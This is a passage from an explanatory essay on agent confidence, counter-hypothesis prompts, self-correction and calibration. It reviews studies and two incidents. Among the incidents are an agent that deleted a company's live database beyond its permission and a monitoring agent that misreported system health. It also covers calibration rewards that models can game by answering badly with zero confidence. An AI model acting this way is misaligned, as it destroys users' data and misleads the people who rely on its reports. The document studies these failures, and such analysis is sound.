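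A cautious reading is that adversarial review lowers all three models' confidence and may improve discrimination in Claude and Gemini. The study doesn't test whether the models differ from each other, so it doesn't show that the prompt works on those two but not on GPT.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of asking for bugs. Adversarial reviewers took almost twice as many steps as standard ones, and a standard reviewer made to read for as long might have found the same faults. A control equivalent to Koriat's supporting-reason group would be a reviewer required to spend 23 steps confirming that the patch is correct.

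Having another model review a patch doesn't solve the problem of overconfidence, because GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both overconfident about each other's work. On 25 tasks, both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT's patches also succeeded more often in the full set, so both models may have recognised the better patches, and GPT's preference for its own work isn't necessarily bias.

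Agreement between models isn't reassuring either. When all three models estimated before the work whether a task would succeed, they agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were right. With adversarial review they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were right. Out of 100 tasks, unanimous mistakes fell from about 76 to 27, while unanimous correct verdicts rose from about 11 to 17. The comparison changes both the prompt and the stage of the work, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the prompt. The results still suggest that a debate between agents shouldn't end as soon as they agree.

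### Platt scaling and the figure of 0.01

If a model's ratings are too high across the board, an alternative to asking for bugs is Platt scaling, which worked so well on the questions about medical images. It turns a stated confidence $s$ into a corrected one,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}} ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers that make the corrected ratings fit the known outcomes best. The number $b$ moves all the ratings up or down, and $a$ sets how strongly the corrected rating responds to the stated one.

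For GPT-5.2-Codex, standard reviews had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 after Platt scaling, compared with 0.30 for uncorrected adversarial reviews. Kaddour and colleagues take this as confirmation that the adversarial prompt gave GPT no information that rescaling couldn't recover.

The 0.01 needs some care, because the paper doesn't describe fitting the curve on some tasks and scoring it on others. If the curve was fitted and scored on the same 100 tasks, a figure near zero was almost guaranteed. The usual fitting method makes the average corrected rating equal the observed success rate, here 35%. And because GPT's ratings barely distinguish good patches from bad, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat and assigns something close to 35% to every patch.

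On new tasks of the same kind, the correction would be less exact, but the ECE would probably still be well below 0.30. A success rate of 35% measured on 100 tasks is typically off by about five percentage points, so an ECE of around 0.05 is a reasonable guess. A change in the work is a bigger danger. If the agent moves to an easier project where 60% of its patches succeed, a curve that predicts about 35% for every patch will be 25 points too low, and someone will have to collect new outcomes and refit it.

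Platt scaling and adversarial review can be combined. A team with a record of past patches could ask for bugs and then rescale the resulting ratings. The only reason to use the adversarial prompt would then be a higher AUROC, since rescaling can't raise it, but the study couldn't establish that the prompt does.

### The price of a harsher review

Adversarial review took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for a standard review. The extra $0.29 is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so it matters mainly if a cheaper method works as well.

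Suppose a team accepts every patch rated 70% or higher, and the study's averages apply. Of 100 patches, about 72 are broken. Standard review lets through roughly 52 of them and adversarial review 32, so the team pays $29 more to stop about 20 broken patches, or around $1.50 each. The team could instead stop some broken patches for free by keeping standard review and raising its threshold to, say, 80%. Both changes will also hold back working patches, so adversarial review is worth the extra money only if it holds back fewer of them than a higher threshold that stops the same number of broken patches. This again depends on AUROC.

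Kaddour and colleagues collected reviewers' estimates but did not have them accept or reject patches, so a low estimate had no effect on the patch. If it had been asked to act, an agent that gave the Open Library patch 25% might have repaired it, asked for help or submitted it anyway.

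## Planning, and whether lower confidence changes what an agent does

How far an agent's confidence has to fall before it should hold back depends on what it stands to gain and lose by acting.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose an action gains $B$ if it works and loses $C$ if it fails, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. An agent that gives the action a probability $p$ of working expects $pB - (1-p)C$ from acting. This is above zero only if

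$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If a failure loses four times what a success gains ($B=1$, $C=4$), the threshold is 80%. The agent still acts if a counter-hypothesis prompt lowers its confidence from 92% to 85%, but a drop to 70% stops it. For an action that saves one hour but could lose 99, the threshold is 99%, so a drop of one or two points can matter. Realistic doubts should almost never stop the agent from making an edit it can undo in seconds.

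The rule depends on an accurate probability. If the action in the first example actually has a 60% chance of working, it loses 1.0 on average. An agent that has lowered its confidence from 92% to 85% still takes the action because it expects to gain 0.25.

Agents can often check before they act. Suppose a check costs $k$, catches every failure and never rejects an action that would have worked. Checking first is then worth $pB - k$. It beats acting unchecked when

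$$k < (1-p)\,C,$$

which means that the check costs less than the loss it prevents on average. It beats doing nothing when $k < pB$. The table uses $B=1$, $C=4$ and a check that costs 0.5.

| Confidence | Act unchecked | Check first | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | +0.60 | +0.42 | 0 | Act |
| 85% | +0.25 | +0.35 | 0 | Check |
| 70% | −0.50 | +0.20 | 0 | Check |
| 45% | −1.75 | −0.05 | 0 | Do nothing |

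The fall in confidence from 92% to 85% made no difference when the agent could only act or refrain, but it leads the agent to check when that is also an option. A prompt that lowers confidence slightly is therefore more useful where checks take little time or effort.

A real check catches only a share $q$ of failures, so running it is better than acting unchecked when $k < q(1-p)C$. In Anthropic's monitoring incident, a second search for the same error name would have had a $q$ of zero because it would not have caught the failure.

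### Do models follow their own estimates?

A model could state a low probability of success and act anyway. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by having models play a software contractor. The model received nine offers of programming work, one after another, and for each it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted job earned $1 if the code passed its tests and lost $1 if it failed, so accepting was profitable on average only if the chance of success was above 50%.

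Half of the jobs came from tasks that all the models had solved, and half from tasks that they had all failed. A model would have earned nothing on average by accepting every offer or by declining every offer, and 50 cents per offer by judging its own ability perfectly. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine offers.

The models' decisions followed their stated probabilities closely. For every model, a probability cut-off that depended only on its profit so far predicted nearly all of its choices. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided roughly rationally, with some dislike of risk, and did badly because their probabilities were too high. This is encouraging for counter-hypothesis prompts, since it suggests that better estimates would lead to better decisions. The link may be weaker in ordinary work, though, because the models in this study had to write their probability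 and decision on the same line, where a contradiction would be obvious.

The prompt told the models to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence, and some learned from theirs during the nine offers. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had dropped to accepting about half of the jobs, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 accepted jobs at almost the same rate throughout and earned about nothing. Sonnet earned more because it declined more jobs. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it was no better than before at predicting which jobs it could do.

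A uniform shift can therefore improve decisions even though it adds no information. Suppose an agent rates four jobs at 90%, 80%, 65% and 55%, and only the first two will succeed. With a threshold of 50%, it accepts all four and earns nothing. If a prompt lowers every rating by 20 points, it accepts only the first two and earns $2. The order of the ratings hasn't changed, but the threshold now separates the jobs that will succeed from those that will fail. Raising the threshold to 70% would have had the same effect without a prompt.

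Deciding whether to continue a task is harder than deciding whether to start it. In another experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software issues and estimated their chance of success again after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on issues they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on issues they failed to solve. Their AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose at first and then fell below its starting level.

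By contrast, Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates fell as separate agents saw more of a coding agent's work. Judging one's own work may explain the difference, since models rate answers labelled as their own more highly, but the tasks and models also differed. Several Sonnet models discriminated better again when a final prompt asked them to assess their submitted solution.

### Premortems

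*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise in which a project team imagines that its project has failed. Team members separately write down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness. The team then collects the reasons, and the project manager uses them to strengthen the plan.

There is less evidence for the premortem than its popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the exercise only increased the number of reasons people gave by about 30%, and that the researchers didn't assess how good the reasons were.

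Collins also describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. When the students then wrote solutions, their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. Whether that increase was justified depends on how good the solutions were, which confidence ratings don't measure.

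In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff had 101 experienced managers and engineers spend 45 minutes, in teams of four to six, looking for risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used brainstorming and others a premortem. Experts judged that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. These teams also found more of the severe risks that the planners of the real project had missed. However, people in a premortem usually write down reasons for the failure alone before sharing them, and this may have helped as much as imagining the failure. The study was also small, with only about 20 teams.

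Two further studies measured what people did next, with conflicting results. In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) had 52 army cadets complete six field exercises in teams, using a premortem for half the exercises and a standard military review of the plan for the rest. The teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less on their original plan when they used a premortem. In a second experiment, a premortem didn't produce significantly different reasons or solutions from a method in which people consider the worst case, so the exact wording may matter little.

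In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. A premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did a premortem were no more likely to act to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction. They also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather.

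That habit might explain why they didn't act, although the researchers don't test this. Someone who expects to fail because of the weather has no reason to prepare differently. The same could happen with an agent that answers "the server might go down" when the useful answer is "I may be connected to the wrong database". Prompting the agent to list only causes it can check or change before it acts could avoid this. The cadets, by contrast, were evaluating plans they were about to carry out together, so they could change what they criticised.

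### Stating doubts before each step

An agent can run a small premortem before every action. *Devil's Advocate* (2024) describes an early version for agents that use websites. Before each action, the agent wrote down how the action might fail and prepared an alternative. It also compared each result with its current subgoal, backtracked if the two didn't match, and reviewed the whole attempt at the end. It completed 23.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a collection of simulated websites, which was 3.5 percentage points more than comparable earlier methods. That figure measures task success with all these steps combined, so it is weak evidence about the value of imagining failure in advance.

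Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use the agent's doubts to decide when it should think again:

1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains its doubts.
2. If its confidence is at or above a threshold, 85% by default, it carries out the action.
3. Otherwise a second prompt tells it to address those doubts, and it makes three new proposals.
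4. The software adds up the confidence behind each distinct proposal and carries out the one with the highest total.
5. The agent keeps the confidence and the explanation in its memory for later steps.

In step 4, two proposals to open the fridge, with confidence levels of 0.7 and 0.8, add up to 1.5 and beat one proposal to search the desk at 0.95. Adding confidence levels stops a single overconfident proposal from winning.

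The researchers tested the parts separately on 140 household tasks in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld) and 140 shopping tasks in a simulated store (WebShop). ECE here compares the agent's confidence at its last step with whether it completed the task.

| Method | Household: completed | ECE | Shopping: completed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 0.306 | 29.3% | 0.335 |
| Double-checks every action | 66.4% | 0.264 | 33.4% | 0.310 |
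| Vote among six proposals at every step | 69.5% | 0.185 | 37.1% | 0.225 |
| Doubts kept in memory, no second prompt | 65.7% | 0.109 | 31.4% | 0.185 |
| Second prompt, doubts not kept | 72.9% | 0.205 | 38.6% | 0.209 |
| Full system | 74.3% | 0.174 | 42.9% | 0.188 |

Keeping the doubts in memory gave the best-calibrated confidence in both settings, but the agent completed only three more tasks out of 140 in each. Success rose much more when low confidence made the agent choose its action again, though part of that gain probably came from having several proposals to choose from. A simple vote, which doesn't use stated doubts, achieved more than half of the full system's improvement.

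Of the 140 household tasks, the full system completed 20 that the plain agent failed and failed five that the plain agent completed. In one of those five, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk. After its confidence fell below the threshold, the second prompt led it to question whether the pen was a pencil, and it searched a drawer until it ran out of steps.

The second prompt also tended to make the agent more confident. In the researchers' tests of different thresholds, confidence rose after more than nine in ten of these reflections, often by more in runs that later failed. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that began with justified doubt, invented a plausible answer to it and then adopted that answer with high confidence. Veinott's students also regained confidence after writing solutions. Telling an agent to list its doubts and then resolve them may leave it more confident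 than before, so it matters whether the resolution involves any new evidence.

The system applies one threshold to all actions in a task, whether the agent is opening a fridge or spending money. Zhang and colleagues propose varying the threshold with the stakes, but they suggest lowering it for risky actions. Under their own rule, a lower threshold triggers fewer second looks, so risky actions need a higher one.

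### Asking the user

Sometimes an agent is uncertain about what the user wants, and more thinking can't resolve that. If a user asks for "a shirt" without giving a colour, the agent can be certain that it has found a shirt and still buy the wrong one. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the agent rate its confidence in the action at each step and, separately, how incomplete the request is, from 0 (only one correct reading) to 1 (critical details missing). If the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask for clarification.

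To test this, Matsnev used versions of the same shopping and household tasks, with details removed from half of the requests. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full one. The comparison prompts asked for a single confidence rating and an explanation of the agent's concerns, missing information and the alternatives it had considered. They also told the agent to seek clarification when a goal was ambiguous. They were thus a kind of counter-hypothesis prompt, but had no rule tying the agent's answer to an action.

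The table gives averages of five models' individual results. A decision is right if the agent asks about an incomplete request or goes ahead with a complete one.

| Prompt | Shopping: right decision | Completed | Household: right decision | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 32% | 10% | 58% | 41% |
| One rating, kept in memory | 29% | 8% | 63% | 41% |
| Separate rating of the request, with the rule | 49% | 10% | 68% | 37% |

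The separate rating clearly made the models better at deciding when to ask questions. But on the shopping tasks, it only brought them up to chance, or right half of the time. With the single rating, they often asked about complete requests and went ahead with incomplete ones.

Matsnev mainly reports F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests the agent asked about. The separate rating raised average F1 from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks and from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks. An agent that always asked would score about 0.67, so agents that ask too much can still score well.

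Better questions also didn't lead to more completed tasks, even though asking revealed the full request. Matsnev found that the agents sometimes spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was clear rather than on the task. Across all the task sets, including ordinary ones with nothing removed, average success fell from 28.6% with one rating to 27.8% with the rating kept in memory and 27.0% with two ratings, a decline small enough to be chance.

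The confidence ratings were more useful for ranking runs than as probabilities. On ordinary shopping tasks, GPT-5.1's final rating had an AUROC of 0.86 with the simplest prompt, but an ECE of 0.48. Across all prompts and task sets, its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, always because confidence was too high. A user could sensibly inspect the least confident fifth of the runs, but accepting every run rated above a threshold such as 0.8 would let through far too many failures. The ranking was also unreliable. On a third set of tasks, which used copies of real websites, the same prompt's AUROC was 0.42, below chance.

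A high AUROC can also be misleading for agents, because failed runs are often longer. One way to rate a whole run is to multiply the confidence ratings of its steps and adjust for the number of steps. On household tasks, this gave GPT-5.1 an AUROC of 0.91 with the simplest prompt. When Matsnev replaced every confidence rating with a random number, the AUROC was 0.92. Rating longer runs lower, without using confidence at all, gave 0.96. A study that reports good discrimination for an agent should show that the agent's confidence ratings distinguish successful runs from failed ones better than the number of steps does.

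### When a search makes the agent surer

Checking first helps only if the agent interprets the result correctly. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, web search for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups: without the tool, when prompted to use it, and after training to use it.

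| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat any results as support for its answer.

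The study doesn't isolate the effect of tool type, because the model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. The model is also very small by current standards. Still, the explanation fits the monitoring agent, which treated a search result of zero as evidence of health. A counter-hypothesis prompt that leads an agent to run more searches could raise its confidence without making it more likely to be right. Asking the agent to state beforehand which result would count against its hypothesis might guard against this, though Xuan and colleagues didn't test such a prompt.

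### Training confidence on outcomes

Prompts ask a model to express doubts it may already have. Training can instead reward it for confidence that matches what happens. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B attempt household tasks several times and state at every step its chance of eventually succeeding. If the confidence at a step was $c$ and the attempt ended in success ($Y=1$) or failure ($Y=0$), the main part of the confidence reward was

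$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2 .$$

This reward is one minus the Brier score, so honest estimates earn the most on average. If the true chance is 20%, saying 20% earns 0.84 on average and saying 50% earns 0.75.

Hathidara tried four variants of this reward. They reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while rewarding only the answer's format left it at 0.43. But much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Successful attempts made up only 5.7% of all steps, partly because failed attempts ran longer, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Reporting 5.7% confidence at every step would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained models' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054.

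The first three steps of each attempt are a better test, because the length of a run can't yet indicate whether it will succeed. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 before training to between 0.74 and 0.79 afterwards. Among the 10% of steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The model had mainly learned to recognise early which tasks it would fail. It didn't get measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an agent needs to do when deciding whether to change course. In a second text-based environment, it did improve at this during the first few steps.

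The agent completed about 20% of the household tasks both before and after training. That isn't surprising, because it couldn't stop, check or ask when its confidence was low during the test. Hathidara used the recorded runs to estimate how well a policy of doing so might work.

Rewarding calibration can also make an agent less accurate. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward that gave 1 for a right answer and subtracted the squared error in confidence. Any answer given with 0% confidence scores zero, right or wrong, so a model can avoid a penalty by answering badly and reporting 0% confidence. On factual questions outside its training set, Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.03, but its accuracy fell from 35% to 21%. A revised reward always gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one. With it, ECE fell to 0.19, accuracy was 37%, and AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

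Nobody has compared outcome training with a counter-hypothesis prompt on the same agent. Hathidara didn't test such a prompt. Zhang and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.11 on household tasks by keeping doubts in memory, but their agent completed about two thirds of its tasks, compared with a fifth for Hathidara's. A prompt is easier to adopt, because training needs access to the model and a record of outcomes. On those household tasks, both methods improved calibration far more than task performance, because neither gave the agent something different to do when it was unsure.

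### Two incidents

In all of these experiments, a wrong decision led to nothing worse than losing an imaginary dollar, wasting a few steps or buying the wrong shirt in a simulated shop. The tests measured jobs declined, tasks completed and questions asked, but none of them counted harmful or irreversible actions.

In Anthropic's account of the monitoring incident, the agent guessed wrong about both the cause of the alert, which it blamed on the release, and the number of affected requests. The rule for checking suggests that the agent's confidence hardly mattered to whether it should have checked. If counting all the errors takes a minute and missing a failure wastes an hour, counting saves time on average at any confidence below about 98%.

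The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database guessed wrongly about scope and permission. Asking would have taken minutes, and a wrong guess could lose the company's data, so the agent needed to be close to 100% confident before acting alone.

No test shows that a counter-hypothesis prompt would have prevented either incident. The monitoring agent might have realized that errors could appear under other names and counted them, or it might have written "six minutes is not much data" and still reported that all was well. The PocketOS agent might have listed deleting the wrong database as a risk, or it might have treated the deletion as a routine step. Software that blocks deletions until a person approves them would work whether or not the agent recognized the risk.

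## When asking for alternatives makes judgement or action worse

A counter-hypothesis prompt can make an agent perform worse than if it had acted on its first answer. The agent can abandon a correct answer, or keep weighing alternatives when it should be reading the logs.

### Right answers lost in review

Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right and then has to look for faults in each one. It repairs a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $f$ of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

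$$(1-a)\,r - a f .$$

If a model starts at 80% accuracy ($a=0.8$) and the prompt leads it to correct 30% of its wrong answers ($r=0.3$) and spoil 10% of its right ones ($f=0.1$), it gains 6 points and loses 8. Accuracy falls by 2 points even though $r$ is three times $f$. The ratio $r/f$ needed to break even is $a/(1-a)$, which rises with the model's initial accuracy, from 1 at 50% to 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%.

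Early tests of self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, often showed no benefit. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on that test look somewhat relevant, so a request to reconsider pushes the model towards one of them.

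Some earlier papers that reported large gains had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop. The model then never reconsiders a right answer, so $f$ is zero and accuracy cannot fall. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the same multiple-choice questions. Another reported gain came from a review prompt that contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without review and 75.1% after it.

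*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on criticising and revising its own answers for up to 15 rounds. When the task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour, accuracy fell from 16% to 2%. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Accuracy rose from 40% to 55% on plans for stacking blocks, where GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans.

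Later models also spoil more answers than they correct when asked to review their work, but the net loss is smaller. *MatSciBench* (2025) had five models without extended reasoning review their answers to materials science questions. They corrected 233 wrong answers but spoiled 342 right ones, and accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points. The models started out about 67% right, which implies that they corrected roughly 14% of their wrong answers and spoiled 10% of their right ones. Accuracy still fell because they had twice as many right answers as wrong ones. In 70% of the spoiled answers, the model had reported an error that wasn't there.

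*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. The table converts some of the paper's counts into the quantities in the formula. The logic puzzles require finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
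|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 76% | 74% | 0% | +18 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84% | 25% | 3.5% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 17% | 63% | +6.5 |

The same model can gain a lot on one task and nothing on another. A model can test its solution to a logic puzzle by substituting the values, so it rarely abandons a correct one. The two Gemini models, which reason at length before answering, improved only slightly on the harder question sets, and neither gain was statistically significant. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves before their first answer.

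DeepSeek's gain is less impressive than it looks. If every question had five options and the model switched 63% of its answers to another option at random, it would lose 63% of its right answers and correct about 16% of its wrong ones. DeepSeek's actual rates were almost exactly the same. When accuracy is this low, even random switching can raise it.

Some models revise almost everything when asked to reconsider. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues propose treating an unusually high revision rate as a warning that the prompt needs changing.

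A sensible remedy is for the model to keep its first answer unless it can demonstrate a specific error. The instruction "reconsider your answer" doesn't require this. In *MatSciBench*, more than half of the successful repairs fixed a wrong formula or a miscalculation, both of which are easy to point to.

### Doubt about sound work

A counter-hypothesis prompt can do harm even when it doesn't change the agent's answer. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks and states 90% confidence. Each success gains 1 and each failure loses 4, so it should act only when its confidence is above 80%. Acting earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$ per task on average. If the prompt lowers its stated confidence to 75%, the agent stops acting and forgoes that 0.5. Over 100 tasks, it avoids about 10 failures but gives up about 90 successes.

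The loss is much smaller if the agent can check instead of stopping. If a check catches every failure but lowers the payoff by 0.5, an agent that believes its chance of success is 75% will check first. It then averages $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ per task, so it loses 0.1 through misplaced doubt instead of 0.5. The developer can avoid this loss by first comparing the agent's stated confidence with its past success rate, and leaving the prompt out when the two already agree.

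Doubt can be misplaced even when the objection behind it is true. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 recent models handle this. Each model had to choose one of four designs for software that runs language models, with help from a simulator that predicts each design's speed. The researchers altered one calculation in the simulator, which changed its predictions for every problem. They then paired problems for which the altered simulator recommends the same design but is right only once. A model that always accepts the recommendation scores 50%, and so does one that always rejects it, even if it picks the right design whenever the recommendation is wrong.

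About a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol identified it nearly every time, but they sometimes dropped a recommendation that the flaw didn't affect. Astra solved both problems of a pair in 79 of 87 attempts and Sol in 65, while every other model did so in fewer than half.

Hwang and colleagues also told three models to check the simulator's code against its specification before recommending a design. With this instruction, two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, found the flaw much more often but didn't consistently make better choices. The instruction mainly changed the balance between trusting the simulator too much and trusting it too little. Like most counter-hypothesis prompts, it also gave the models a hint that something was wrong.

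Asking models later to review their choice and name any limitation that mattered had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices but made 10 correct ones wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the review helped mainly by restoring sound recommendations they had dropped at first, so a review can remove misplaced doubt as well as create it. Hwang and colleagues had no comparison group that only got more time, and the review also let models open files they had skipped, so the request itself may not explain the changes.

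The study suggests that after asking "What could be wrong?", the prompt should also require the agent to answer "Would that change what I should do?" In the monitoring incident, a flaw in the search mattered because it could have hidden a failed release, but a typing error in the release notes would not have mattered.

### Alternatives that make the first answer look tested

An agent can also list several rival hypotheses, dismiss each in a sentence, and return to its first answer more confident than before. The list then looks like evidence for that answer, although the agent has learned nothing new. Zhang and colleagues' agents, for example, usually became more confident after reflecting on their doubts.

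He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure a general form of this problem, which they call belief entrenchment. Someone who puts an event at 70% and can predict that further thought will take them to 80% should say 80% now. For a rational reasoner, then, the starting belief shouldn't predict the direction of later changes. He and colleagues fit the line

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

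to many pieces of reasoning, where $b$ is the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero, and a positive score means that reasoning tends to push beliefs further in the direction they already lean. At a score of 0.075, a claim that starts at 90% gains 6 points more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 10%.

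The researchers tested six models on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about which scientific papers to accept. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with no prompt, a difference well within the margin of error. The prompt seemed to help with forecasts, though not for every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.002 to 0.016. On forecasts, higher scores went with worse Brier scores.

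The measure has a weakness because another model rated the strength of each belief from the text. A model that opens cautiously and states its conclusion more firmly would get a positive score even if its view never changed. The direction of the effect does fit *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025), which reports that a model's initial belief affects both the reasoning it writes and how it uses that reasoning to pick an answer.

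Models trained to reason also usually confirm their first answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined how eight such models continued after first reaching an answer to mathematics problems, and over 90% of their reflections left the answer unchanged. This does no harm when the answer is right. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so lengthy self-checking is a poor sign that the answer was in doubt.

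*DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new facts count against it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Several models correctly said that a new fact weakened the conclusion but still answered that the conclusion followed. But turning on thinking mode suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. He and colleagues tested only one model trained for extended reasoning, so their result may overstate the problem in current models.

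The closest evidence on whether models pad their lists of alternatives comes from reviews of scientific papers. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) cites a finding that AI reviewers noticed problems humans had missed, but repeated one another and exaggerated minor points. In one set of the paper's own AI-generated reviews, nobody had yet supported, narrowed or rejected 96.3% of the concerns, so a long list of objections can go almost entirely untested.

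A prompt can require the agent to cite an observation that rules out each rival hypothesis it dismisses, and to mark the hypothesis as open if it has no such observation. A short note such as "The errors may have other names (not checked)" is more useful to a user than a paragraph on why that seems unlikely.

### Thinking instead of looking

For an agent, time spent on alternatives can replace the tool call that would have settled the matter. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied about 4,000 runs in which 19 models tried to fix real software issues. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback from its environment, and describe three patterns:

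- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent writes ever more elaborate plans and carries out little of them.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, it issues a chain of dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- **Premature disengagement:** it ends the task because it predicts the outcome, without running anything to confirm it.

A model rated each run from 0 to 10 for overthinking, with no information on which runs had succeeded. Models with higher ratings fixed fewer issues. Reasoning models averaged 3.5, and other models averaged 2.2. Hard issues could cause both the long deliberation and the failures, so the correlation doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures.

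The overthinking scores were useful for choosing between runs, though. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the issues for $400 with low reasoning effort, and 29.1% for $1,400 with high effort. Running the low-effort version twice and keeping the run with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3% for $800.

Telling a model to think less may not help. At low effort, o1 had a slightly higher overthinking score (2.8) than at high effort (2.4). A version of o1 that could call tools directly, instead of writing out commands as text, had a much lower score (1.05) and fixed 47.7% of the issues. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that direct tool use explains the whole improvement, because it helped much less on another benchmark. All of these models are now old.

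*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples of reasoning that interfered with gathering evidence. In one, the model worked through a calculation without running code and reached a confident wrong answer, when running the code would have given the right one. In another, a strong prior belief led the model to search for confirmation, while the same model without extended thinking used a neutral query and found the answer. In a third, the model reasoned that an online document would be inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. These cases were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such failures are.

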